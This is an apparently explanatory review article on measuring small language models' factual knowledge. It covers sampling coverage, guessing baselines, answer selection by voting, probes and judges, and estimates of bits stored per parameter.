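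With enough varied guesses at playing positions, a small model's coverage can approach a large model's even without any stored information about the players. A spouse's name is much harder to guess by chance, so coverage on that relation is better evidence that the model has stored something about the person. An average over all 24 relations doesn't show this difference.

Yona and colleagues point out that the comparison gives the list an advantage, because its k answers are all different, whereas k samples from a model contain many repeats. Suppose a model knows nothing about a player and picks uniformly at random among 52 positions. A list covers all of them in 52 tries, but the model has only a 64% chance of having picked the right one after 52 samples and needs 155 to reach 95%. Repeats therefore put even an unbiased guesser at a disadvantage for the first couple of hundred samples, but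 by 1,000 it would almost always have found the right answer. On playing positions, the model still did worse than the list at large k, so its guesses must have been far from uniform, with a few wrong answers recurring often.

The temperature of 0.7 made such repeats more common. For a one-token answer, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raises the ratio between two probabilities to the power 1/0.7, so a right answer that was 100 times less likely than the most likely answer becomes about 720 times less likely. A higher temperature, or an instruction to give a different answer each time, would probably help the models catch up with the list. But on relations with few possible answers, most of that gain would come from more efficient guessing.

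From these results, Yona and colleagues suggest that a model either knows an answer, in which case it appears within the first few samples, or can do little better than an informed guess. The mixture's success supports this in practice, since later samples were less useful than entries on a list, but it does not show that every right answer that appears late is a guess. On Natural Questions, reinforcement learning raised the Qwen2.5 7B model's single-answer score from 21.4% to 34.1% on facts it had not been trained on. The training probably could not have picked out those answers if the model had no information about them.

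The experiment has other limits. With 128 questions, a coverage of 50% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Gemma 2 is the only series for which the experiment compares two known sizes. Yona and colleagues stopped at 1,000 samples to save computation, and their baseline only works where answers are short and recur. They expect guessing to matter elsewhere too, citing a question from Natural Questions about which land mammal has the longest tail. The answer, the giraffe, is not common in the training set, but anyone who goes through the known land mammals will reach it.

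### Multiple choice

Guessing helps most on multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU. With four options, k independent random guesses give coverage of 1 − 0.75ᵏ, which is 94% after ten guesses. The table also shows coverage for a guesser who never repeats an option, and for a test with ten options, as in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Tries | Four options, random | Ten options, random | Four options, no repeats |
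|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| 2 | 44% | 19% | 50% |
| 4 | 68% | 34% | 100% |
| 10 | 94% | 65% | 100% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 88% | 100% |

Suppose a small model knows the answers to half the questions on a four-option test, a large model knows 80%, and both guess at random on the rest. With one try they score 62.5% and 85%. After ten tries each, their coverage is 97.2% and 98.9%. The gap shrinks from 22.5 percentage points to 1.7, although the small model still knows far fewer answers. Normalised coverage can help only for the first three tries, because listing the four options reaches 100% coverage on the fourth, which makes the formula divide by zero.

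A larger model's advantage can be smaller than the gain from guessing twice. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2, a series of models whose training data are public, on multiple-choice questions generated from documents in those data. The model with 7 billion parameters answered 75.5% of the questions from academic texts and 70.1% of those from web pages correctly, while the model with 32 billion parameters scored 83.0% and 80.2%. The larger model therefore led by 7.5 points on academic texts and 10.1 on web pages, whereas a second try gives a random guesser with four options 19 points.

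Ye and colleagues also asked about events that took place after the models' release. To exclude any facts the models might have stored, they kept only questions that all three sizes they tested had answered wrongly in 11 attempts each without seeing any options. With the options shown, the 7-billion-parameter model still answered about 33% of these questions correctly, and the 32-billion-parameter model about 44%. The larger model was apparently better at recognising a plausible option for an event it had no stored facts about. Part of a large model's lead on multiple-choice tests can therefore come from better guessing, so single-attempt scores, too, are an imperfect measure of stored facts.

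Real models choose some options more often than others, so their coverage will rise more slowly than in the table. When Ye and colleagues sampled repeatedly, the 7-billion-parameter model gave its most common choice 87% of the time on the academic questions and 83% on the web questions, against 95% and 90% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Because the small model's answers vary more, it tries more of the options, and its coverage can gain more from extra samples for that reason alone.

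### Ranks instead of samples

In *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared models of different sizes without drawing any samples. In their test, called Survival Game, they gave a model a question and looked at the score it assigned to every possible next token. The failure count is the number of tokens that scored higher than the correct one, so it is 0 if the correct token ranks first and 30 if it ranks 31st. When an answer had several tokens, they gave the model the correct earlier ones before checking the next.

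They applied it to Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro, among other tasks, using models from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. Very large failure counts became rarer as models grew. Most of the improvement came between 0.5 and 16 billion parameters, with slower progress after that. Like the single-answer scores, this suggests that larger models rank right answers higher, but it does not show how many samples a small model would need.

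The failure count can understate how many random samples are needed, because working down a ranked list tries each token once, while random sampling can draw the same probable tokens repeatedly. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.999 and the right one comes second with 0.0005. The failure count is 1, but drawing the right token takes 2,000 samples on average. The rank gives only a minimum for this average. If the right token ranks r-th, at least r − 1 others are at least as probable, so its probability is at most 1/r and drawing it takes at least r samples on average.

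Supplying the correct earlier tokens makes the task look even easier, because a sampled answer has to get every token right. The method can also make the task look harder than it is, because it counts a failure when a token ranked above the right one begins an equally good answer. For example, the higher-ranked token may be a person's first name where the reference gives only the surname.

Zhan and colleagues draw the much stronger conclusion that the models they tested on the three question-answering benchmarks would need infinitely many attempts, on average, to correct their mistakes. They describe the failure counts by a power law, in which the share of cases with x failures is proportional to x⁻ᵅ. If such a law continued without end, the average number of failures would be infinite whenever α was 2 or less, and α was below 2 for all the models on these benchmarks.

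Ranks cannot literally be infinite. The failure count can never exceed the size of the vocabulary, and on MMLU-Pro anyone who tries the ten options in turn fails at most nine times. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the possible answers are finite, and use "infinite" as an approximation for failure counts close to those from blindly trying every possibility.

An exponent below 2 does not show that counts are that high. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and α = 1.5, the average over the cases a model gets wrong at first is about 300 failures, while trying the tokens in random order would take about 75,000. At α = 1, the average is about 12,000, which is high but still only a sixth of the random-order figure. Whether an average is infinite also depends entirely on counts far beyond 100, where the data are thinnest. To estimate α for models of different sizes, the researchers fitted the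 power law to counts between 10 and 100, because the points beyond 100 were scattered.

For repeated sampling, by contrast, the average number of tries can be infinite, since a model may repeat a wrong answer without limit. If the share of questions still unsolved after k tries falls as k⁻ᵇ, the average is infinite whenever b is 1 or less, and Levi fitted exponents of about 0.35 on mathematics problems. But an infinite average is a poor measure of how useful a model is, because a model that answers 99% of questions on the first try and never gets the rest also has one. Coverage at a stated number of samples is more informative.

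Zhan and colleagues also extended their trend line and estimated that a model would need about 10²¹ parameters for trial and error to become reliable on knowledge questions. That is ten orders of magnitude more than their largest model has, too far to extrapolate a straight line from present models with much confidence.

### Asking a model for everything it knows

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, had models list what they knew instead of answering fixed questions. The lists covered three fields: deep learning, machine-learning systems and probabilistic methods. A program first asked the model to divide a field into five parts and each part into five topics. It then asked for factual statements about each of the 25 topics, and kept asking until little new appeared or it had done 15 rounds. A second language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, helped remove duplicates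 and decided which statements to accept.

The researchers pooled the accepted statements from three sizes of Llama 3.1 and calculated each model's share of the pool, which they call recall.

| Llama 3.1 model | Share of the pooled statements | Statements that passed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 27.3% | 81.2% |
| 70 billion | 36.9% | 89.0% |
| 405 billion | 39.0% | 87.7% |

By this measure, the smallest model produced 70% as much as one with 50 times as many parameters. Almost all of the gain came between 8 and 70 billion parameters. The three averages stayed in the same order when the researchers varied the thresholds for removing duplicates. Their results for single fields are less reliable because two tables in the paper disagree. In deep learning, the 70-billion-parameter model leads the largest one in one table and trails it in the other.

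The shares add up to 103.2%, so only about 3% of the pooled statements can have come from more than one model. Probably each model wrote down a different selection from a much larger stock of facts, or the program failed to recognise the same fact in different words. The instructions for removing duplicates told the judge to keep both statements if one gave more detail than the other, which would have preserved many near-repetitions. If the shares measured knowledge of a common stock of facts, they would mean that the largest model lacked nearly every fact the smallest one wrote, which is hard to believe of three models from the same series writing about standard topics.

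The paper mostly describes its final check as an audit of relevance, but the instructions also require statements to be factually correct. The judge had no sources to consult, so it relied on its own memory to decide whether statements were true. Machine-learning researchers then reviewed 96 statements without seeing the judge's decisions. They accepted 47 of the 48 the judge had approved and 9 of the 48 it had rejected.

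The paper reports no factual errors among these 56 statements, but they are the ones the reviewers had already accepted, so the result is close to circular. The reviewers confirmed about 80% of them as correct and considered the rest niche but plausible. The audit is therefore a loose test of truth, and a confidently stated fabrication on an obscure point could pass.

Other results in the paper suggest that size is only one influence on the count. In a separate comparison using the same procedure, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters produced about 10,900 accepted statements over the three fields, nearly as many as the 11,300 from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. Counts also differed between the two experiments for the same model. The smallest Llama model produced 2,968 accepted statements on probabilistic methods in one and 2,208 in the other. The way of asking made a larger difference. With the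 largest Llama model, dividing each field into 25 topics yielded about 20 times as many accepted statements as repeatedly asking "What else?" about the whole field.

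## Can the right answer be picked out of the samples?

A small model usually can't pick the right answer out of its own samples without outside help. In the most complete experiment so far on factual questions, 1,000 samples included a right answer to 44.3% of the questions, but the best method of choosing among them was right on only 23.7%. A single greedy answer was right on 21.2%.

Trivia answers can't be checked by running tests, as programs can, so a selection method has to use information from the model. This can be how often each answer appears in the samples, the probability the model assigns to it, the model's reply when asked to check it, or the numbers the model computes internally while processing it.

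### Voting

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the answer that appears most often among the samples. It works when the right answer is the model's most likely one, even if the model gives it less than half the time.

Suppose instead that a model gives the right answer with probability 0.3 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.4. The remaining 0.3 is spread over so many other answers that none comes up twice. With ties broken at random, the results are as follows.

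| Samples | Coverage | Chance that the vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 11% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

As the number of samples grows, coverage approaches 1, but voting settles on the wrong answer. After k samples, the wrong answer leads by 0.1k votes on average, while the typical random variation in that lead is 0.83√k. At 100 samples the lead is 10 votes and the variation is 8, so the right answer can still win by chance. At 1,000 samples the lead is 100 votes and the variation is only 26. Voting helps slightly with only a few samples, because the scattered answers get one vote each and are eliminated.

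With unlimited samples, voting picks the model's most likely answer, so it is right exactly when that answer is correct. Greedy decoding approximates the same choice, so voting is unlikely to add much on short factual answers. The two differ when the most likely first token doesn't lead to the most likely answer. If 40% of a model's answers begin with "Anna", split evenly among four surnames, and 30% are "Maria Berg", greedy decoding starts with "Anna" but voting picks "Maria Berg".

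Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, showed that accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of votes grows. In their simplest case, each question has two possible answers, and the model is right more than half the time on easy questions and less than half the time on hard ones. Suppose 60% of the questions are easy, and the model is right 85% of the time on those and 40% of the time on the rest. One sample per question gives an accuracy of 67%. Voting over five samples raises this to 71%, but voting over 101 lowers it to 61%, because accuracy on the easy questions is already near its maximum with five votes, while more votes keep lowering accuracy on the hard ones.

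The researchers saw this rise and fall with GPT-3.5 on 500 fact-checking questions as they increased the number of calls from 2 to 1,000. On one claim, the model gave the right verdict 34% of the time and the same wrong one 56%, much like the invented example above.

Voting can hurt small models on hard questions more often than it helps. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared voting over 64 samples with single samples on hard science problems, and voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of them. Neither the leading answer's share of a few early votes nor the model's uncertainty about its tokens predicted which problems voting would help with.

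Voting does better on MMLU, though it still falls well short of coverage. In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026), Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters got 68.2% of 500 questions right with one sample and 72.4% with a vote over four. Those four samples included the right option on 85.0% of the questions. With 32 samples, the gap between coverage and voting was 22.4 percentage points for Llama and 10.8 for a Qwen model. Much of this gap may come from lucky guesses, which no method could reliably pick out.

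### Scoring each answer

Voting needs many samples because it estimates probabilities by counting. Anyone who can run the model directly can instead calculate each answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, then choose the most probable answer. This penalises long answers, because each extra token multiplies the result by a number below one. A common correction is to use the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Both methods favour the answers the model is most likely to produce, so they fail on the same kind of question as voting.

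Another method is to show the model a question with a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is correct. The score, usually called P(True), is the probability the model gives to the reply that means "correct". This could work better than choosing by the probability of the answer itself, because recognising a fact may be easier than producing it.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to judge statements of these facts before they could answer questions about them. During later training on other material, they lost the ability to judge statements more slowly than the ability to answer questions. A small model may therefore be able to check some answers that it rarely gives.

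The fourth method uses the model's internal computations. For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear classifier, or probe, multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is right. The weights come from training on answers already marked right or wrong, so this method, unlike the others, needs an answer key for some questions, though not for the ones it is later used on.

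### A thousand samples per question

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on closed-book questions. Instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 billion) each answered about 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions on four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. The researchers chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and usually unambiguous, which makes lucky guesses less of a problem than in the earlier experiment on all 24 relations.

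The researchers generated one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1 for each question. Another model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, graded the answers against the reference. They checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand and estimated that 91% to 100% of the answers it accepted were right, depending on the relation.

They trained the classifier on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. For each question, they sampled one right answer and one wrong answer at a high temperature, so that the classifier would learn to compare answers to the same question. If most of the wrong answers had come from questions the model could not answer, the classifier might have learned to recognise unfamiliar questions instead.

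| Method of choosing the answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 16.4% | 12.3% | 11.3% | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Highest probability | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Classifier | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Perfect selection | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

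A perfect selector would pick a right answer whenever the samples include one, so its accuracy would equal coverage. At 1,000 samples, that is 23.1 percentage points above greedy decoding. The classifier gains 2.5 of those points, about a ninth, and voting gains 0.8. By comparison, going from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised Qwen2.5's greedy accuracy on Natural Questions by 3.8 points. The comparison is rough because the questions and models differ, but it suggests that choosing among 1,000 samples with the best selection method improves accuracy less than doubling the model's size.

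The classifier's gain looks much larger, at 10.4 points, when measured against a single random sample. Most of that gain comes from the temperature, because at temperature 1 these models often draw an answer worse than their most likely one. Greedy decoding avoids this while generating only one answer.

### How to measure knowledge by ranking

Gekhman and colleagues wanted to know whether models store more facts than their answers reveal. For this they needed a definition of knowledge that doesn't depend on a single answer. They take all the right and plausible wrong answers to a question, form every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, and compute

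K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

K depends on the scoring method, so probability, P(True) and the classifier each have their own K. A stricter measure, K\*, is 1 if every right answer outranks every wrong one and 0 otherwise. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used one wording to save computation. It also replaced the full set of plausible answers, which for a question about a spouse would include billions of people, with the model's own samples plus the reference answer.

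One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. It never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". A thousand samples would include about 12 that say "Volvo", which is enough for coverage, but a majority vote would choose "BMW", with about 760 votes.

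Two right and four wrong answers form eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Probability ranks three of these pairs correctly, so K is 0.375. P(True) ranks five correctly, and gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score of 0.98. The classifier ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 1.

The classifier had the highest average K for every model and relation. It beat the best of the other methods by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) came second in every case, which is further evidence that models can recognise some answers they seldom produce.

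These gains in ranking don't carry over to accuracy because the right answer is chosen only if it outscores every wrong one. If a question has one right answer and 200 wrong ones, and two of the wrong ones score higher, K is 0.99 but the chosen answer is wrong. Drawing more samples also adds wrong answers that might score highest.

### Answers that never appear

On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. When the researchers added the reference answer to the list, the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer on 9% of all questions. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only questions where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

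Adding the reference answer wherever the samples lacked it would raise the classifier's average accuracy from 23.7% to 32.0%. Mistral would gain most, going from 22.0% to 33.9%, and Gemma least, from 23.7% to 27.6%. Sampling alone could not reach these scores, because the added answers come from the answer key. The gains suggest that part of the problem is the models' failure to generate the right answer, and that a better selection method alone would not solve it.

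Gekhman and colleagues conclude that a model can know an answer perfectly and still almost never generate it. Chance alone can't explain the result. Their audit of the grader covers about 315,000 answers to the questions about spouses, or more than 200 per question for each model. A classifier that scored that many answers at random would rank the right one first less than once in 200 questions. Across all four relations, the actual classifier ranked the right answer first in about one in six of the questions with no right sample.

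It is less clear that the classifier recognised the fact itself, since partial information may be enough. If a model has stored only that a writer was Norwegian and worked in the 1920s, and its samples are mostly English names, a classifier could pick out the one Norwegian name from that period. The added answer would then rank first because it was the most plausible on the list, and another Norwegian of the same generation might have ranked first too if added instead.

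The classifier could also have gained an advantage unrelated to facts by learning to prefer tidy database entries. In training, the right answers matched the database's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at temperature 2, which often produces odd text. In the test, the missing right answers again came from the database and the wrong ones from sampling.

One could test both explanations by adding wrong answers from the same database, matched for nationality, period and fame, and measuring how often the classifier ranks those first. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses a similar control in a different experiment on stored but unrecalled facts. It compares the first token of the right answer with the first tokens of equally probable wrong answers of the same type. Until someone runs such a control on the classifier, the 9% is better read as an estimate of how often a model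 has some useful information about an answer it never gives than as a count of facts it knows perfectly.

### What do classifiers read?

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper on factual questions, supports the modest gains in *Inside-Out*. It trained a classifier on answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions and tested it on TriviaQA, EntityQuestions, Natural Questions and SimpleQA Verified. The two models used, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters and Ministral 3 with 8 billion, reason in text before answering. The classifier read the hidden state after the reasoning and just before the answer.

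The classifier's probabilities were much more accurate than the confidence the models expressed in words. On SimpleQA Verified, for example, Qwen3's stated confidence was off by 66 percentage points on average, while the classifier's estimate was off by 7.5. But when Xi and colleagues used the classifier to choose among up to 32 samples, it did about as well as majority voting and far worse than perfect selection.

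They found the reason by comparing samples within each question. Given a random right sample and a random wrong sample for the same question, the classifier scores the right one higher about 65% of the time for Qwen3 and 64% for Ministral, compared with 50% by chance. This is no better than counting how often each answer appears. The classifier does better on every benchmark when the two samples can come from different questions, because it mainly distinguishes questions the model can answer from those it can't.

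That is useful for deciding when to trust a model, but it doesn't help choose between two answers to the same question. When asked which British city was the first European City of Culture, in 1990, Qwen3 answered "York" (the correct answer is Glasgow) with a stated confidence of 85%. The classifier lowered this to 66%, which is still high for a wrong answer. On multiple-choice questions, neither the classifier nor any other measure of confidence detected errors that the model repeated regardless of the order of the options.

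Xi and colleagues' classifier may have been weak partly because its training set mixed questions the model could answer with questions it couldn't. Gekhman and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Inside-Out*, but their classifier still beat voting by only 1.7 percentage points.

A classifier can do well without using any information specific to the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares classifiers with a baseline that uses only features of the question, such as its length, its subject and the year it mentions. A classifier shows that the hidden state holds extra information only if it beats that baseline.

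As another control, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used one model's hidden states to predict whether a different model of similar size would answer a question correctly. On complete sets of factual questions, this mostly worked as well as using the answering model's own hidden states, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. Any two of their three models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of questions.

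They then looked only at the questions on which two models differed. Predictions from a model's own hidden states were about 5% better on these questions when they were factual, but no better when they were mathematical. So hidden states seem to contain a little information about what a particular model has stored. These classifiers received only the question, so they could not have chosen between candidate answers.

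A classifier may also fail on a new kind of question. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested 16 open models on three sets of statements. They found that common methods for using a model's hidden states to judge whether a statement is true didn't transfer reliably and sometimes did worse than asking the model.

### Judges that make mistakes

A user could also have a judge check the samples one at a time and stop at the first one it accepts. If the judge never accepted a wrong answer, accuracy would equal coverage. But even occasional mistakes by the judge limit accuracy, no matter how many samples the user draws.

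Let p be the chance that a sample is right, a the chance that the judge accepts a right answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If these stay the same from sample to sample, the chance that the accepted answer is right is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

The formula doesn't include the number of samples. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that the judge will accept one, but not that the accepted answer is right.

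Davidson and colleagues provide realistic values for a and f. They asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 about the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. The model accepted 80% of the right scores and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, so a is 0.80 and f is 0.12.

| Chance that a sample is right | Chance that the accepted answer is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 87% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 1% | 6% |

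The judge helps most on questions where the model is already fairly accurate. Drawing many samples raises coverage mostly on questions where each sample has at most a few per cent chance of being correct, and most of the answers the judge accepted on those questions would be wrong. For half of the accepted answers to be right when 5% of samples are correct, the judge could accept no more than about 4% of wrong answers.

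Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this limit in programming. They drew at least 200 solutions per problem from each model, accepted those that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and then checked the accepted programs with a much larger set of tests. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were faulty. For several models, the accepted programs were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of sampling could have closed the gap.

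They also calculated that if a faulty program does some harm, the best number of attempts is often below ten, even when computing costs nothing. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, so a program that passes late is more likely to have passed by mistake.

Trivia questions don't have even incomplete tests like these, so the judge will usually be a language model. If the small model judges its own samples, it is likely to make the same errors in judging as it made in answering. Davidson and colleagues found that smaller versions of commercial models kept the ability to accept true statements better than the ability to reject false ones. When the researchers changed a fact during training, models gave the new answer but often accepted the old one as correct too. On questions about weekly music charts, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 also accepted wrong answers, and were more likely to do so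 if the song had held the same position a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten. Near misses of this kind are probably common among a model's own wrong answers.

Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If each judge has a 60% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority of three will accept it 65% of the time and a majority of eleven 75% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that this can happen when judges share blind spots. It also reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often than those from weaker models. This is compatible with the results of Stroebl and colleagues. A stronger model produces fewer wrong outputs, so they can still make up a smaller share of what passes.

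A judge can also replace right answers with wrong ones. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) tested this on difficult multiple-choice science questions, with five samples per question from a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. In 88% of cases all five samples gave the same option, so selection could not change the answer. The first sample was right in 283 of 594 cases, and in 18 others a later sample was right. One language-model judge picked the right answer in 5 of those 18 cases but replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 15 of the 283, so accuracy was lower than if it had always kept the first answer.

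### Help from outside the small model

A search engine or a larger model would judge the samples better, but the result would no longer measure what the small model can do. A search engine that can confirm when Mohammed Racim was born could also have supplied the date, so the test is no longer closed-book. With a larger model as judge, the knowledge used to choose the answer comes from that model's parameters. In the extreme case, the small model could answer every question about a footballer's position by listing all 52 positions. Its coverage would be perfect, and the final accuracy would depend entirely on the judge.

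The small model's candidates can still help the judge. When asked directly, GPT 5.4 gave the right basketball score only 50% of the time. When shown the right score and a wrong one separately, it accepted only the right one in 70% of cases and only the wrong one in 2.4%. It accepted both or neither in the rest, and choosing at random in those cases would bring its accuracy to 84%. A large model could therefore do better with a small model's suggestions than with its own first answer, if the right answer is among them. A fairer comparison would let the large model generate its own candidates and choose from those.

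*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) made a similar comparison on competition mathematics. Replacing a weaker model's majority answer with one from another model could improve its results, but the experiments did not show any advantage over using the more accurate of the two models alone.

Models that can look things up still have to choose between answers. In *TrustMargin* (2026), models answered questions once from memory and once with retrieved documents. Always choosing the better of the two answers would have scored about 11 to 13 points higher on a measure of word overlap than always using the stronger source. The paper's method achieved 25% to 41% of that gain.

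Combining several small models is another way to bring in outside knowledge, since each will have stored somewhat different facts. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) proposes voting across different models on reasoning tasks, on the grounds that different models share errors less often than repeated samples from one model do. A comparison with a large model should then count the parameters of all the small models together.

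On trivia, very small models may disagree too much for their votes to be informative. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) tested three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on closed-book TriviaQA, using their agreement to decide when to pass a question to Llama 3.1 8B. Their answers were short and often different, so agreement was a weak signal. Even always choosing the best of the three small models' answers would have closed only half of the gap between the group and a single 3-billion-parameter model.

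## How many facts can a small model store?

In controlled experiments, language models store roughly one to four bits of information per parameter. At two bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters could store 100 million simple facts, far more than any trivia benchmark covers. Real models of that size store far fewer, because most facts appear too rarely in their training text and learning the rest of that text uses some of the same capacity.

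### Counting facts in bits

Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit of information, and choosing among D of them takes log₂ D bits. A founding year in a 500-year span therefore carries about 9 bits. One of the 52 playing positions in EntityQuestions carries at most 5.7 bits, and one of its 9,608 children's names at most 13.2. A 20-bit fact identifies one of about a million possibilities. One billion parameters at two bits each hold 2 billion bits, enough for 100 million 20-bit facts if the model stores nothing else.

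The figure of two bits comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch on invented biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, in varied wording. All of these except the place of work were chosen at random, so a model could learn them only by storing them. The place of work depended only on the employer, so it took no extra storage. Excluding the name, each person's details contained 47.6 bits of information.

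To see how they measured storage, take one attribute with D equally likely values, and let p be the probability the trained model gives to the right one. Specifying the value takes log₂ D bits without the model and log₂(1/p) bits with its help. The model has therefore stored

log₂ D − log₂(1/p)

bits about it. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, which makes 16 bits. A model that gives the right date a probability of one half has stored 15 of them, and a model that does no better than chance has stored none. Adding this up over all people and attributes, together with a similar term for the names, and dividing by the number of parameters gives bits per parameter.

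When each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored slightly more than two bits of knowledge per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. The model's depth and width made little difference. Each parameter normally takes up 16 bits of memory. Compressing parameters to 8 bits barely reduced the knowledge stored, but compressing them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

The models could also recall most of their stored facts when answering questions. Allen-Zhu and Li trained them further on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Only the models filled to the limit lost accuracy, by a factor of about 1.2.

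### Why another experiment found nearly four bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that language models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so each string carries 704. Because the strings were random, a model could predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The researchers calculated storage by the same kind of subtraction, and enlarged the dataset until the total stopped rising. The maximum averaged 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.8 with 32-bit ones, so doubling the memory used for each parameter increased storage by only 9%.

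Morris and colleagues describe the older figure as an estimate obtained by compressing parameters, but Allen-Zhu and Li measured two bits before compressing anything. The tasks probably explain more of the difference. With random strings, every token counts towards the total, and the model only has to continue text it has already seen. With biographies, only the names and attributes count, and the model must also learn English sentences and connect each fact to a name however the sentence is worded.

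Training length also differed. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 strings. It trained for a million steps of 2,048 strings each, so it would have seen each string in a dataset of 36,000 more than 50,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each biography.

A third experiment suggests that the number of bits a model can store per parameter depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach but had models memorise random labels, and found 0.78 bits per parameter. The table converts each result into 20-bit facts, although only the biographies contained anything like facts.

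| What the model memorised | Bits per parameter | 20-bit facts per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings, 16-bit parameters (Morris and colleagues) | 3.5 | 175 million |
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 100 million |
| Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 50 million |
| Random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.78 | 39 million |
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures, compressed to 4 bits | 0.7 | 35 million |
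| Biographies, 100 exposures, mixed with other text | 0.05 | 2.5 million |

All of these models had at most 500 million parameters, so applying the figures to larger ones is an extrapolation.

### Why real models hold less

At two bits per parameter, the answers to all 95,000 questions in TriviaQA would fit into about a million parameters, even at 20 bits each. Small models still fail on trivia because training doesn't distinguish the facts that someone will later ask about from everything else on the web, so all of it competes for the same parameters.

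Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much this competition reduces storage. In one experiment, an eighth of the training text described the people the model was tested on. The rest described 100 million others, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. When the model saw each fact about the tested people 100 times, it stored about a twentieth as much about them as it did without the extra text. Even with 1,000 exposures per fact, it stored less than it did with 100 exposures and no extra text.

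The type of extra text mattered a great deal. Text that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm. Putting a special token in front of every useful biography shrank the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Real web pages carry similar signals, such as the site's name, and models could learn from these which pages are rich in facts.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. The estimate is based on a count of about 20 billion words and their belief that these words hold fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. It also assumes that the model gets enough training on every fact. A footballer's birthplace may appear on only three web pages, and no realistic number of passes over the web would give a model 1,000 differently worded statements of it.

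### Rare facts

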